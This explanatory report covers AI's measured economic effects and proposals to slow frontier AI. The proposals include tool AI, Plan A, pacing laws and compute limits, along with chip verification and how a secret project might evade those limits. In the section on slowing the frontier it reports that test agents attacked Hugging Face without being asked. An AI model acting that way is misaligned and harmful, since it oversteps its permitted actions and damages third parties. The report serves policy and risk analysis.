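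More of the gain is lost between releasing software and getting people to use it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of them attract almost no users. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, notes that neither downloads nor user reviews have kept up with releases.

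The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones. Total use could also stay flat even if the apps improved, because people have only so many hours a day to spend on them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where AI may have done more good. He and colleagues studied a company that sells to businesses, but they did not measure whether its customers benefited.

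Writing code faster would do little to loosen these limits. A model reliable enough that nobody had to check its work would help much more, but building one might take a real advance. In the meantime, companies can train more reviewers, improve automatic tests and spend more time deciding what is worth building.

### From one task to the whole economy

Economists use a rule called Hulten's theorem to estimate what savings on single tasks add up to. If a task accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for about 1% less. AI mainly saves labour, which is only part of total costs, so the formula becomes

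productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average saving per task × labour's share of costs

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital together.

The best-known estimate is a low one. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, started from a finding that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the American economy, weighted by its value. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of that work within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. For the saving per task he took 27%, the average of the 14% from the customer-support study and 40% from an experiment on writing. Labour makes up about 57% of costs in the industries concerned, so

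0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

The total gain over ten years is about 0.7%, or less than a tenth of a percent a year. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to a little over 0.5% because he expects AI to save less on tasks that are harder to learn.

For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025), Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations with its users and judge how long each task would have taken without AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average and that its help had saved 80% of that time. Anthropic estimates that if everyone in the United States adopted the models of 2025 over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year.

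For large savings, economists use logarithms. A worker who needs a fifth of the time can do five times as much, and ln 5 is about 1.61. An extra 1.8% a year for ten years is 18%, so the share of tasks must be about 0.18 ÷ 1.61, or 11.2%. With labour at 60% of costs, the formula gives

0.112 × 1.61 × 0.6 ≈ 0.108

or a total gain of 10.8%.

Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's own research institute in September 2026, used the same formula for three scenarios that run to 2030. They attach no probabilities to them. All five estimates can be set side by side:

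| Estimate | Share of tasks done with AI | Saving per task | Total productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 4.6% | 0.27 | 0.7% |
| Tamkin and McCrory, over ten years | 11.2% | 1.61 | 10.8% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest change by 2030 | 4% | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial change by 2030 | 12% | 0.45 | 3.2% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme change by 2030 | 30% | 0.80 | 14.4% |

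The savings are expressed as logarithms except in Acemoglu's case, where the difference is small. The formula is only approximate for large changes, and the full model gives 13.4% in the extreme scenario. Companies also invest in more equipment, so total output rises by more than productivity and is 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% higher in the three scenarios than without AI.

Acemoglu's estimate differs from Tamkin and McCrory's mainly in the saving per task. Tamkin and McCrory's share of tasks is 2.4 times Acemoglu's, but their saving per task is six times his. That saving is also the weakest number in their calculation, because it comes from Claude's estimates of its own usefulness. They tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 real programming jobs with recorded times. The estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the true times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, so they are informative.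 But Claude has no record of what users do after the conversation ends. For example, it estimated that its help cut the preparation of a school curriculum from four and a half hours to 11 minutes, though a teacher would surely spend longer than that reading the result.

Even modest checking greatly reduces the gain. At an 80% saving, a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with AI. If the user then spends half an hour checking and correcting the work, the total is 48 minutes. The logarithmic saving falls from ln(90 ÷ 18), or 1.61, to ln(90 ÷ 48), or 0.63, and the gain for the whole economy falls from 10.8% to about 4%. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic roughly halved its forecast in early 2026, after it began to count how often Claude failed at the tasks people gave it.

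Using logarithms also raises the result, because it assumes that when some work becomes much cheaper, people buy much more of it. If people wanted the same mix of work as before, an 80% saving on 11.2% of the work would cut total hours by about 9% and raise output per hour by about 10%, rather than 18%. Use of new apps has stayed flat, which suggests that demand for at least some kinds of cheap software doesn't grow that fast.

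The three scenarios differ more in the share of tasks AI is used for than in how much it saves on each task. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, the share rises by a factor of 7.5 and the saving by a factor of less than three. The share is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks AI can help with by how often people use it for them. Korinek and colleagues put these at 14% and 10% for mid-2026.

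This makes it possible to work out roughly what existing AI could add if it never improved. With the starting saving from the substantial scenario, 0.35, the gain in mid-2026 was

0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 × 0.6 ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%. If people used AI every time they did one of these tasks, the 10% would become 100% and the gain would be 2.9%, close to the figure for the whole substantial scenario. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people tend to start with the cases in which AI helps most. On the other hand, the 14% comes from data gathered in late 2025 and gives only half weight to tasks in which AI assists a person, so it may be too low.

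### Adoption and the model overhang

A Census Bureau survey found that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms are larger than average and employ 32% of workers. By the summer of 2026, the share of firms using AI had reached 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If it kept rising by four points every eight months, it would take nearly ten more years to reach 80%. This is only a rough guide, because adoption usually speeds up partway through.

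Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow progress of this kind in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan adds a fourth stage, after invention, product development and adoption, in which organisations change to suit the technology. He thinks this stage is the slowest, takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. He speculates that if agents learn to write large and reliable programs, companies may have software made to fit their needs instead of buying the same products as everyone else. That would change the role of software companies and whom they employ.

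These stages can be far apart, as they were at the company in He and colleagues' study. The share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90% in little more than a year, so adoption can be very quick where managers push and pay for it. But the managers had changed little besides how engineers wrote code. The company still measured success by counting pull requests and had not found a new way to review them all.

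Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, uses the term "model overhang" for abilities that trained models already have but people don't yet use. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability*, he thinks these abilities will become useful only once someone finds the right application or way of asking. He expects progress to come from systems that combine several models, keep a memory and use tools safely. Microsoft sells such systems and would benefit if customers shared his view.

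In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote in a post that even if development stopped with that month's models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, there would still be "a decade of major changes" in medicine, law, education and programming (quoted in AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI*, 2025). The more optimistic forecasts from banks and consultancies at the time also mostly assumed AI of this kind, rather than machines as capable as people.

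The evidence from programming partly supports Nadella and Mollick. A study by He and colleagues found that developers' output kept rising for months as they gained practice, but it couldn't separate out the effects of three frontier models released in that period. If practice accounts for much of the rise, output would have kept growing without new models. But Demirer and colleagues found that the gains followed the dates of major model launches. Autocomplete alone raised software releases by 10%, compared with 30% for all three generations of tools, so two thirds of the gain depended on tools that came after autocomplete. Some of that came from better software around the models, which engineers could have built without newer models, but agents also needed models that could reliably work through many steps.

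The overhang is real, but nobody knows how large it is. One way to find out would be to keep a group of companies on a fixed model for two or three years, give them all the training and software they wanted, and see when their gains levelled off. Companies that run open models on their own computers could do this today.

### Who gains and who loses

Productivity can rise while many workers lose income. If a company replaces staff who earn $50,000 a year with software that costs $45,000, the economy gains $5,000, but the workers lose $50,000 in wages unless they find other work. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation". It is the worst kind for workers because the savings are too small to create many new jobs. If the software costs $5,000, the company saves $45,000, which leads to lower prices, higher profits or new spending, and some of that spending creates jobs elsewhere.

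Some people ask AI to do a whole task, while others work through the task with it. Anthropic (2026) classed 45% of Claude conversations in November 2025 as whole-task requests and 52% as collaboration. Companies that build Claude into their own software hand over whole tasks in about three quarters of cases, according to figures that Korinek and colleagues use. As agents spread, users may hand over whole tasks more often.

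In the substantial scenario, 75% of AI use is automation, and the economy creates one new task for every four it automates. Office and professional workers' wages in 2030 are 0.3% lower than they would be without AI, while other workers' wages are 5.9% higher. Cooks, electricians and care workers gain because the economy is larger and their work is in greater demand. Owners of capital gain most, with 18.9% more income, compared with 1.4% more for workers as a whole. Unemployment among office and professional workers rises from 2.9% to 4.5%.

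In the extreme scenario, nearly 18% of these workers are unemployed and almost all of the increase in output goes to owners of capital. In the modest scenario, overall unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. The model leaves out robots, which could take away some of the manual workers' advantage. It also assumes that someone who changes occupation immediately earns that occupation's normal wage, although studies of past layoffs found that people who had to change occupation usually took a pay cut.

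So far, the labour market as a whole looks most like the modest scenario. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed jobs to payroll records up to 2024. They ruled out chatbots having changed earnings or hours by more than a percent or two on average. Those records end before agents came into wide use.

The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their August 2026 update found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap was 13% in the first version of the study, a year earlier. Many of these young people may have found other kinds of work, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of them are unemployed.

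This is compatible with the customer-support study, in which beginners gained most, because a tool that makes beginners more productive can also reduce the number a company needs. Agents are best at small, well-defined tasks, such as fixing a simple bug or summarising documents, which companies used to give to new recruits.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Most jobs that AI can help with are done on a computer, so people can also do them from home, where beginners are harder to train. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found that software engineers at a large company got about a fifth more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates, and that junior engineers lost the most when they were apart. Companies with staff at home may therefore have decided to hire people who already know the job.

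Two facts suggest that remote work does not explain the whole gap. Remote work spread in 2020, but the gap began to open only after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In the first version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also still found a gap when they left out jobs that people can do from home. Other possible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' excessive hiring during the pandemic. Comparing companies that have brought their staff back to the office with similar ones that have not would help test the remote-work explanation. If remote work is to blame, the first group should be hiring beginners again.

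If AI is the main reason companies are hiring fewer beginners, those companies may save money now but have too few people who can check the code in ten years. In the study by He and colleagues, reviewers were overloaded because judging AI's work takes experience, which people usually get in junior jobs. Companies could keep hiring beginners and have them learn by reviewing what the agents write, though hardly anyone has yet tested how well people learn that way.

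## Proposals to slow the frontier and use existing models

Offices, clinics and laboratories have barely begun to reorganise around the AI models they already have. Some people conclude that the world can afford to slow the frontier while everyone catches up. Their argument has three premises:

1. Existing models, and narrow ones built with the same methods, could do much more good than they do now.
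2. The gravest risks come from the next jumps in capability.
3. Governments or companies can hold back those jumps and still keep most of the benefits.

If all this is true, it makes sense to pause or slow frontier development and focus on using existing systems. Breast screening, weather forecasting and driverless taxis support the claim that existing AI has unused benefits, because none of them needs a more capable general-purpose model. Most of the disagreement is about where the risks come from and whether anyone can separate them from the benefits.

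The risks have looked less hypothetical since July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. Although Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the attack did little economic damage, he worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on existing models. A freeze would leave those models in place, and their makers would still have to fix them.

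### From a six-month pause to tool AI

In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if developers refused. The institute called for a "long AI summer", in which people would enjoy the systems they had and society would have time to adapt, but no major developer paused.

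Amodei thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more about what can go wrong from today's models. This is a fair criticism of the letter as a plan for safety research, but it doesn't address the "summer". If developers had stopped at GPT-4 for good, the Swedish screening trial, the learned weather models and Waymo's taxis would probably still have gone ahead, but today's coding agents and the mathematical results of 2026 would not exist.

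In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, judges an AI system on three properties: autonomy, or how independently it acts; generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can handle; and intelligence, or how well it does them. He would prohibit systems that have all three at or above the level of the best humans and allow those that lack at least one. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. A program that answers hard questions on any subject is general and intelligent, but it isn't autonomous if it can't act on its own. Aguirre calls the permitted systems "tool AI" and proposes that people build them instead.

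Nobody can measure these properties exactly, so Aguirre adds two limits that regulators could check. He would cap the total computation behind any AI output, including training, at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ operations a second. As of March 2025, no trained model had reached the first limit. He would also make developers of systems that combine the three properties strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even without proof of negligence. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control.

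The online edition of *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, argues that tool AI can provide almost everything people want from AI. Biologists, for example, would get powerful tools instead of millions of digital geniuses to replace them. The chapter acknowledges that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but doesn't try to estimate it.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The statement was probably easier to agree on because it left out how a law would define the threshold for superintelligence and how to enforce the ban. It also asked for less than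 Aguirre does, since a company could build AI as good as the best human experts without breaking the ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

### What the newer proposals would stop

One proposal would ban only work towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, no system can yet do this entirely on its own. The ban would cover training AI to do AI research and to carry out the kind of long strategic plans it would need to take power. Developers could still make models for biology, chemistry or mathematics, and businesses could keep using AI to write ordinary software. On this view, a pause might speed up science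 in the short run, because companies would have to redirect the large sums they now spend on automating their own research.

The most detailed plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI. Its *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A" as a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

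Plan A would slow AI development without freezing it at today's level, so it would not give people a decade to get used to the models of 2026. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, describes how it would work. The two governments set a shared limit on AI capabilities and raise it together in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and use huge numbers of these AI systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. By 2036 or 2037 in this scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs.

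Kokotajlo has also considered a real freeze, and thinks that AI held at its present level would still change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. That is a guess, but it fits fairly well with how slowly companies have adopted AI so far. He and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt something like his own plan at 5% to 20%, and he sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if they do.

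Amodei wants much less. In September, he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety standards that companies must meet before advancing further. The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one.

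If each new generation of models were delayed by 60 to 90 days, it would take four to six generations to gain a year. Even that is an upper limit on the time gained, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which would take 26 generations to add up to a year. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* (2026), the company has moved some staff to safety and security work and plans to move another 100.

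In Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a voluntary agreement under which each frontier developer would use at least 75% of its computing power to serve businesses, researchers and the public. He cites an estimate that the share is now below 40%, but doesn't name the source. Kokotajlo, who worries far more about superintelligence, has suggested a similar rule with an 80% minimum.

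A percentage limit would slow research only for a while. Cutting research from 60% to 25% of a company's computing power would reduce the computing power it gets by a factor of 2.4, but a company that doubled its total computing power every year would make up the loss in about 15 months. The agreement would also need a strict definition of serving users, because a company that ran its own model to write training code could otherwise count that as serving users.

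Thayer wants the freed computing power to help cure cancer before Trump's term ends in January 2029, and suggests that computation may now be the bottleneck in biomedical discovery. Even if he is right about discovery, clinical trials would take too long to meet that deadline. Rentosertib is already in phase 3 and may not be approved until about 2030.

| Proposal | What stops | What continues | How long | Who enforces it |
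|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, or that exceed the computing limits | Narrow, weak or passive systems | Until people know how to build the rest safely and choose to | Governments and courts, with help from chip makers |
| Ban on self-improvement work | Training AI to do AI research | Specialised models and most commercial AI | No fixed period | Regulators who inspect training runs |
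| Plan A | Rapid self-improvement, then all progress beyond top experts | Slower progress up to that level | Until about 2040 | The United States and China, inspecting each other |
| Pacing the frontier | Models that fail safety tests, and use of a new model to build its successor for 60 to 90 days | Frontier development at a slower rate | An extra year or two | Governments and evaluators inside companies |
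| 75% for users | Research beyond a quarter of a company's computing power | All uses and some frontier research | No fixed period | Nobody by law, though evaluators would check |

### Can benefits come without the frontier?

Aguirre admits that improving a system in one of his three respects tends to improve it in the others, so it may be hard to make a very general and intelligent system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. Liability helps a little, because a developer who wants lighter treatment has to prove that its system is narrow or passive. The makers of breast-screening software could do that easily, but the makers of a coding agent could not, because an agent that writes booking software for a hospital can also write training code for the next model.

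A ban on self-improvement work runs into the same problem during training. A company could include practice at AI research and claim that it also makes the model better at biology. Regulators would have to review the data and exercises in each large training run and decide which to allow, often while arguing with people who know more than they do.

The line is much clearer for the narrow scientific models. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a model like Evo 2 is

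operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which implies about 2.2 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly 1/450 of Aguirre's limit. A research institute could train a far larger DNA model and stay well below that limit. Such a model could still be misused, as Evo 2's developers recognised, so it would need its own safeguards.

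A more serious difficulty is that the most impressive research results of 2026 came from frontier models. An unreleased OpenAI model wrote the 722 mathematics manuscripts, and Claude agents designed proteins that bound to most of their targets. Supporters of a freeze can answer that these models already exist and nobody proposes deleting them, and that doctors made the 18 rare-disease diagnoses with a model from 2025.

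That answer works for past results but not for results that next year's model might have produced. The loss would probably show first in mathematics, where results are quick to check. Patients would notice it later, because new drugs would still need trials.

Specialisation might make up for some of the loss. The case for banning only self-improvement work includes a guess that a model trained only on biology, with as much computing power and data as a frontier model, would be 10 to 100 times more capable in that field. Nobody has tried this, and it isn't clear whether "10 times more capable" would mean finding ten times as many drugs, making a tenth as many errors, or something else.

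Evidence from existing systems is mixed on whether specialised models make better use of computing than general ones. AlphaFold, which was designed for one problem, did far better than anyone had expected. But Physical Intelligence's robots got worse when the company removed training data from other kinds of robot, so broad training can help with a narrow job. Anthropic's general-purpose model has also started to predict protein structures. More computing wouldn't supply the laboratory measurements that biology often lacks. A laboratory could compare the two approaches on a smaller scale by giving a specialised model and a general one the same computing budget and testing them on experiments that neither had seen.

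### How anyone would check

Frontier AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Aguirre would use this concentration to enforce his limits. Manufacturers could build each chip to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to stop working unless it regularly received a new licence.

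A chip could also prove roughly where it is. An inspector's computer sends it a message, the chip signs the message with a secret key and sends it back, and the computer measures the time *t* that this took. Nothing travels faster than light, whose speed is *c*, so the distance to the chip can't be more than

*d* = *c* × *t* ÷ 2

If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Replies to inspectors in several places narrow down its location.

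Limits on computing power get weaker as software improves. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of frontier models, a government that wanted to hold capability steady would have to lower its limit every year:

limit after *n* years = 10²⁷ ÷ 2.5ⁿ

After ten years, the limit on training compute would be about 10²³ operations, a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. By then it would restrict many universities and small companies, as well as narrow models the size of Evo 2 unless the law exempted them. Aguirre accepts that the limits would become harder to maintain and hopes they would at least give people time to work out better rules.

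Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would trace existing chips through sales records, move them to registered data centres and let each other's inspectors in. Inspectors at the factories would track new chips. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects these measures to account for 98.5% of chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

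That decade depends on how fast the software improves. Suppose that training a dangerous model would keep all of a country's chips busy for two months. A secret project with 1.5% of those chips would need 11 years. But if the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, the project could wait three years and then finish the training in under nine months. Plan A makes this worse by requiring companies to publish their research, which a secret project could read. Plan A argues that companies would put less effort into finding better methods if they couldn't keep them to themselves, and that regulators would steer them towards using more chips instead. This might work, but it is a guess about how thousands of researchers would behave.

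A ban that covered only self-improvement work would be even harder to enforce, because counting chips would not show inspectors how companies were using them. But AI companies would have less reason to cheat, since they could keep selling AI for every other purpose, whereas a general ban on large models might put them out of business.

Amodei's proposals would be simpler to administer. Evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do, and the government could block models that failed their tests. Critics doubt this is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm. But he objects to the strategy behind the proposals. Anthropic hopes to lead the field and so push its rivals to adopt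 better safety practices, but Mowshowitz replies that its lead also pushes them to build superintelligence faster. Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants a ban.

### China, and what happens if a deal fails

American officials most readily object that China would carry on and overtake the United States. Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. He would keep American restrictions on chip exports, which help preserve the country's lead, and use part of that lead to proceed more carefully. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese companies largely build on American advances, so a slower American frontier would slow them too. This would be true only while they stayed behind.

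Plan A is meant to work even if neither country trusts the other. Alexander thinks China might agree because it has similar worries about AI and is currently losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The two governments took a first step in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though this is a much smaller commitment than opening their data centres to each other's inspectors.

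Alexander expects any such deal to collapse eventually. He cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Those treaties held for decades, but Russia suspended its part in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The likelihood of collapse is his main reason for not asking for a 50-year pause. He also thinks that hidden chips and cheaper hardware would make a long pause steadily harder to police, and that the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent.

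If a deal failed, the race could resume at a higher speed. Kokotajlo estimates that by then the world might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began. Work that would have taken all the world's chips a year at the start of the deal would then take between four days and five weeks, if computing power were the only limit. Plan A would therefore let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. The centres could have remote switches for this purpose, or be built in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. Some new American centres might go to Mongolia and some Chinese ones to Canada. Either government seems unlikely to agree to this soon.

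A simpler solution would be to build fewer chips. Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe a similar "Plan S", a nearly complete pause of unspecified length, but prefer Plan A. Hospitals, offices and laboratories need chips to run existing models, so building fewer would also hurt the people a consolidation is supposed to help. The same chips can train new models, so a government can't build up enough for wide adoption without also making a future race faster.

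Even if a slowdown later broke down, it would have been useful if researchers had spent the time learning how to control AI. The restarted race would be faster, but the people running it would know more, and nobody can say which effect would be larger.

### Who would pay for the work

Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, partly because they expect the next models to be much more valuable. If governments banned those models, investors would withdraw some of that money, and companies would lose some of the engineers who improve existing systems. Google DeepMind, for example, which makes frontier models, also made AlphaFold, AlphaGenome and the best hurricane forecasts.

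Aguirre replies in *Engineering the future* that companies would put their resources into making smaller systems better and more specialised, and that start-ups might have more room. The market for existing models is large, but this argument is less convincing for research whose main reward is scientific, or for drugs, including antibiotics, that sell badly. Competition would also push down the price of a frozen model once every company could match it. Users would benefit, but companies would have less profit to spend on weather models or snakebite treatments, so governments might have to pay for more of this work.

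Investors don't seem to mind a short delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the postponed training. But one morning's prices are weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a ten-year freeze.

### If superintelligence isn't coming

Alexander concedes that if AI will lead only to a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. Some of Plan A's critics think that outcome is quite likely, and that slowing AI would then delay those inventions for no reason. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, also oppose drastic restrictions. They would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse as AI spreads.

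Aguirre answers that people can still build superintelligence later if they wait, but may not be able to undo it if they build it too early. A sceptic could reply that the same argument applies to almost any new technology, and waiting doesn't help a patient who dies in the meantime. The strength of Aguirre's argument depends on the evidence that the danger is real. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can get out of control, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is possible.

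Some proposals would also do more harm than others if they turned out to be mistaken. If full recursive self-improvement is impossible, the main losses from banning it would be the inspectors' salaries and any useful research they blocked by mistake. A 90-day wait would also do little harm. A limit on computing power that governments lowered every year would do far more, because it would hold back useful general-purpose models whether or not a dangerous one could ever exist.

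## What a ten-year delay would cost and gain

Holding back useful models could also lead to deaths. If superintelligence is possible and would cure diseases, some people it could have saved will die during a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million in ten years.

The World Health Organization estimates that 68 million people died in 2021, an unusually high number because of the pandemic:

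| Cause | Deaths in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Heart disease, stroke and other cardiovascular diseases | 19 million |
| Cancer | 10 million |
| COVID-19 | 8.8 million |
| Chronic lung diseases | 4 million |
| Diabetes | 2 million |
| All other causes, including dementia, injuries and other infections | 24 million |

Most of these diseases become much more common with age, so a treatment that slowed ageing might prevent many of them at once. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He still wants to slow the development of frontier AI, even though his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

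Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to surgery on someone with severe heart disease, who may die from the operation but may also die waiting for a better surgeon. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because the world is not like a healthy person taking a pointless risk.

### A break-even model

A simple model illustrates what the choice depends on, though nobody knows most of the numbers. Let *r*₀ be the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone if companies build superintelligence now, and *r*₁ the chance if they build it after a delay of *D* years. Let *m* be the share of people who die each year, and *s* the share of deaths during the delay that superintelligence would prevent and existing AI would not.

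If companies build now, a person alive today escapes the catastrophe with probability 1 − *r*₀. If they wait, the person must also avoid dying of something that superintelligence would have cured, so the probability is (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *mDs*). The two are equal when

*r*₀ − *r*₁ = (1 − *r*₁) × *m* × *D* × *s*

About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. With a ten-year delay, *s* at 50% and *r*₁ at 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95 × 0.0075 × 10 × 0.5, or about 3.6 percentage points. For people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from more than 8.6% to 5%. A two-year delay would need to cut the risk by only 0.7 points.

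Saving lives with existing AI lowers *s*, which reduces the loss from waiting. Suppose superintelligence would prevent 60% of the deaths in those ten years, and existing AI could prevent a sixth of those, or 10% of all deaths. Then *s* is 50%. If wider adoption raised the 10% to 30%, *s* would fall to 30% and the break-even point would fall to 2.1 points.

But 10% of all deaths is about 6 million a year, and nobody has shown that existing AI prevents anywhere near that many. The Swedish screening trial didn't measure deaths, and rentosertib may not work. If existing AI prevented almost no deaths, *s* would be 60% and the break-even point would be 4.3 points.

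Bostrom also thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years without it. Most people could then expect to survive the wait, and they would lose less than in a ten-year wait at today's death rates.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which here means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years of life. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer average life whenever

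(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

However, a choice can raise the average length of life and still be terrible for most people. A reader commenting on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* imagined killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, so the world would be better off by this measure. Bostrom's later models partly address this by giving less weight to each extra year in an already long life.

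He then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk every year. In this version, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, and the risk shrinks at a rate *k*. The best wait is

*t* = (1 ÷ *k*) × ln(*r*₀ × (*m*₀ + *k*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁))

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
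|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. In the same year, 2.5% of people die in Bostrom's model, and about four fifths of them would have survived a launch, which is a loss of about two points. The two effects nearly cancel, which is why the best wait is so short. It is also short when safety research is very fast, because little time is needed, or very slow, because a long wait achieves little.

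The 2.5% death rate has a large effect on these results. Bostrom chose it because a constant rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years of life. But it also means that 22% of people now alive would die within ten years, about three times as many as the current world death rate of roughly 0.75% implies. Real deaths come later, because most people are young or middle-aged. With a death rate of 0.75%, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of about 11 years rather than 8.1 months. The justified wait is probably a little shorter than 11 years, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

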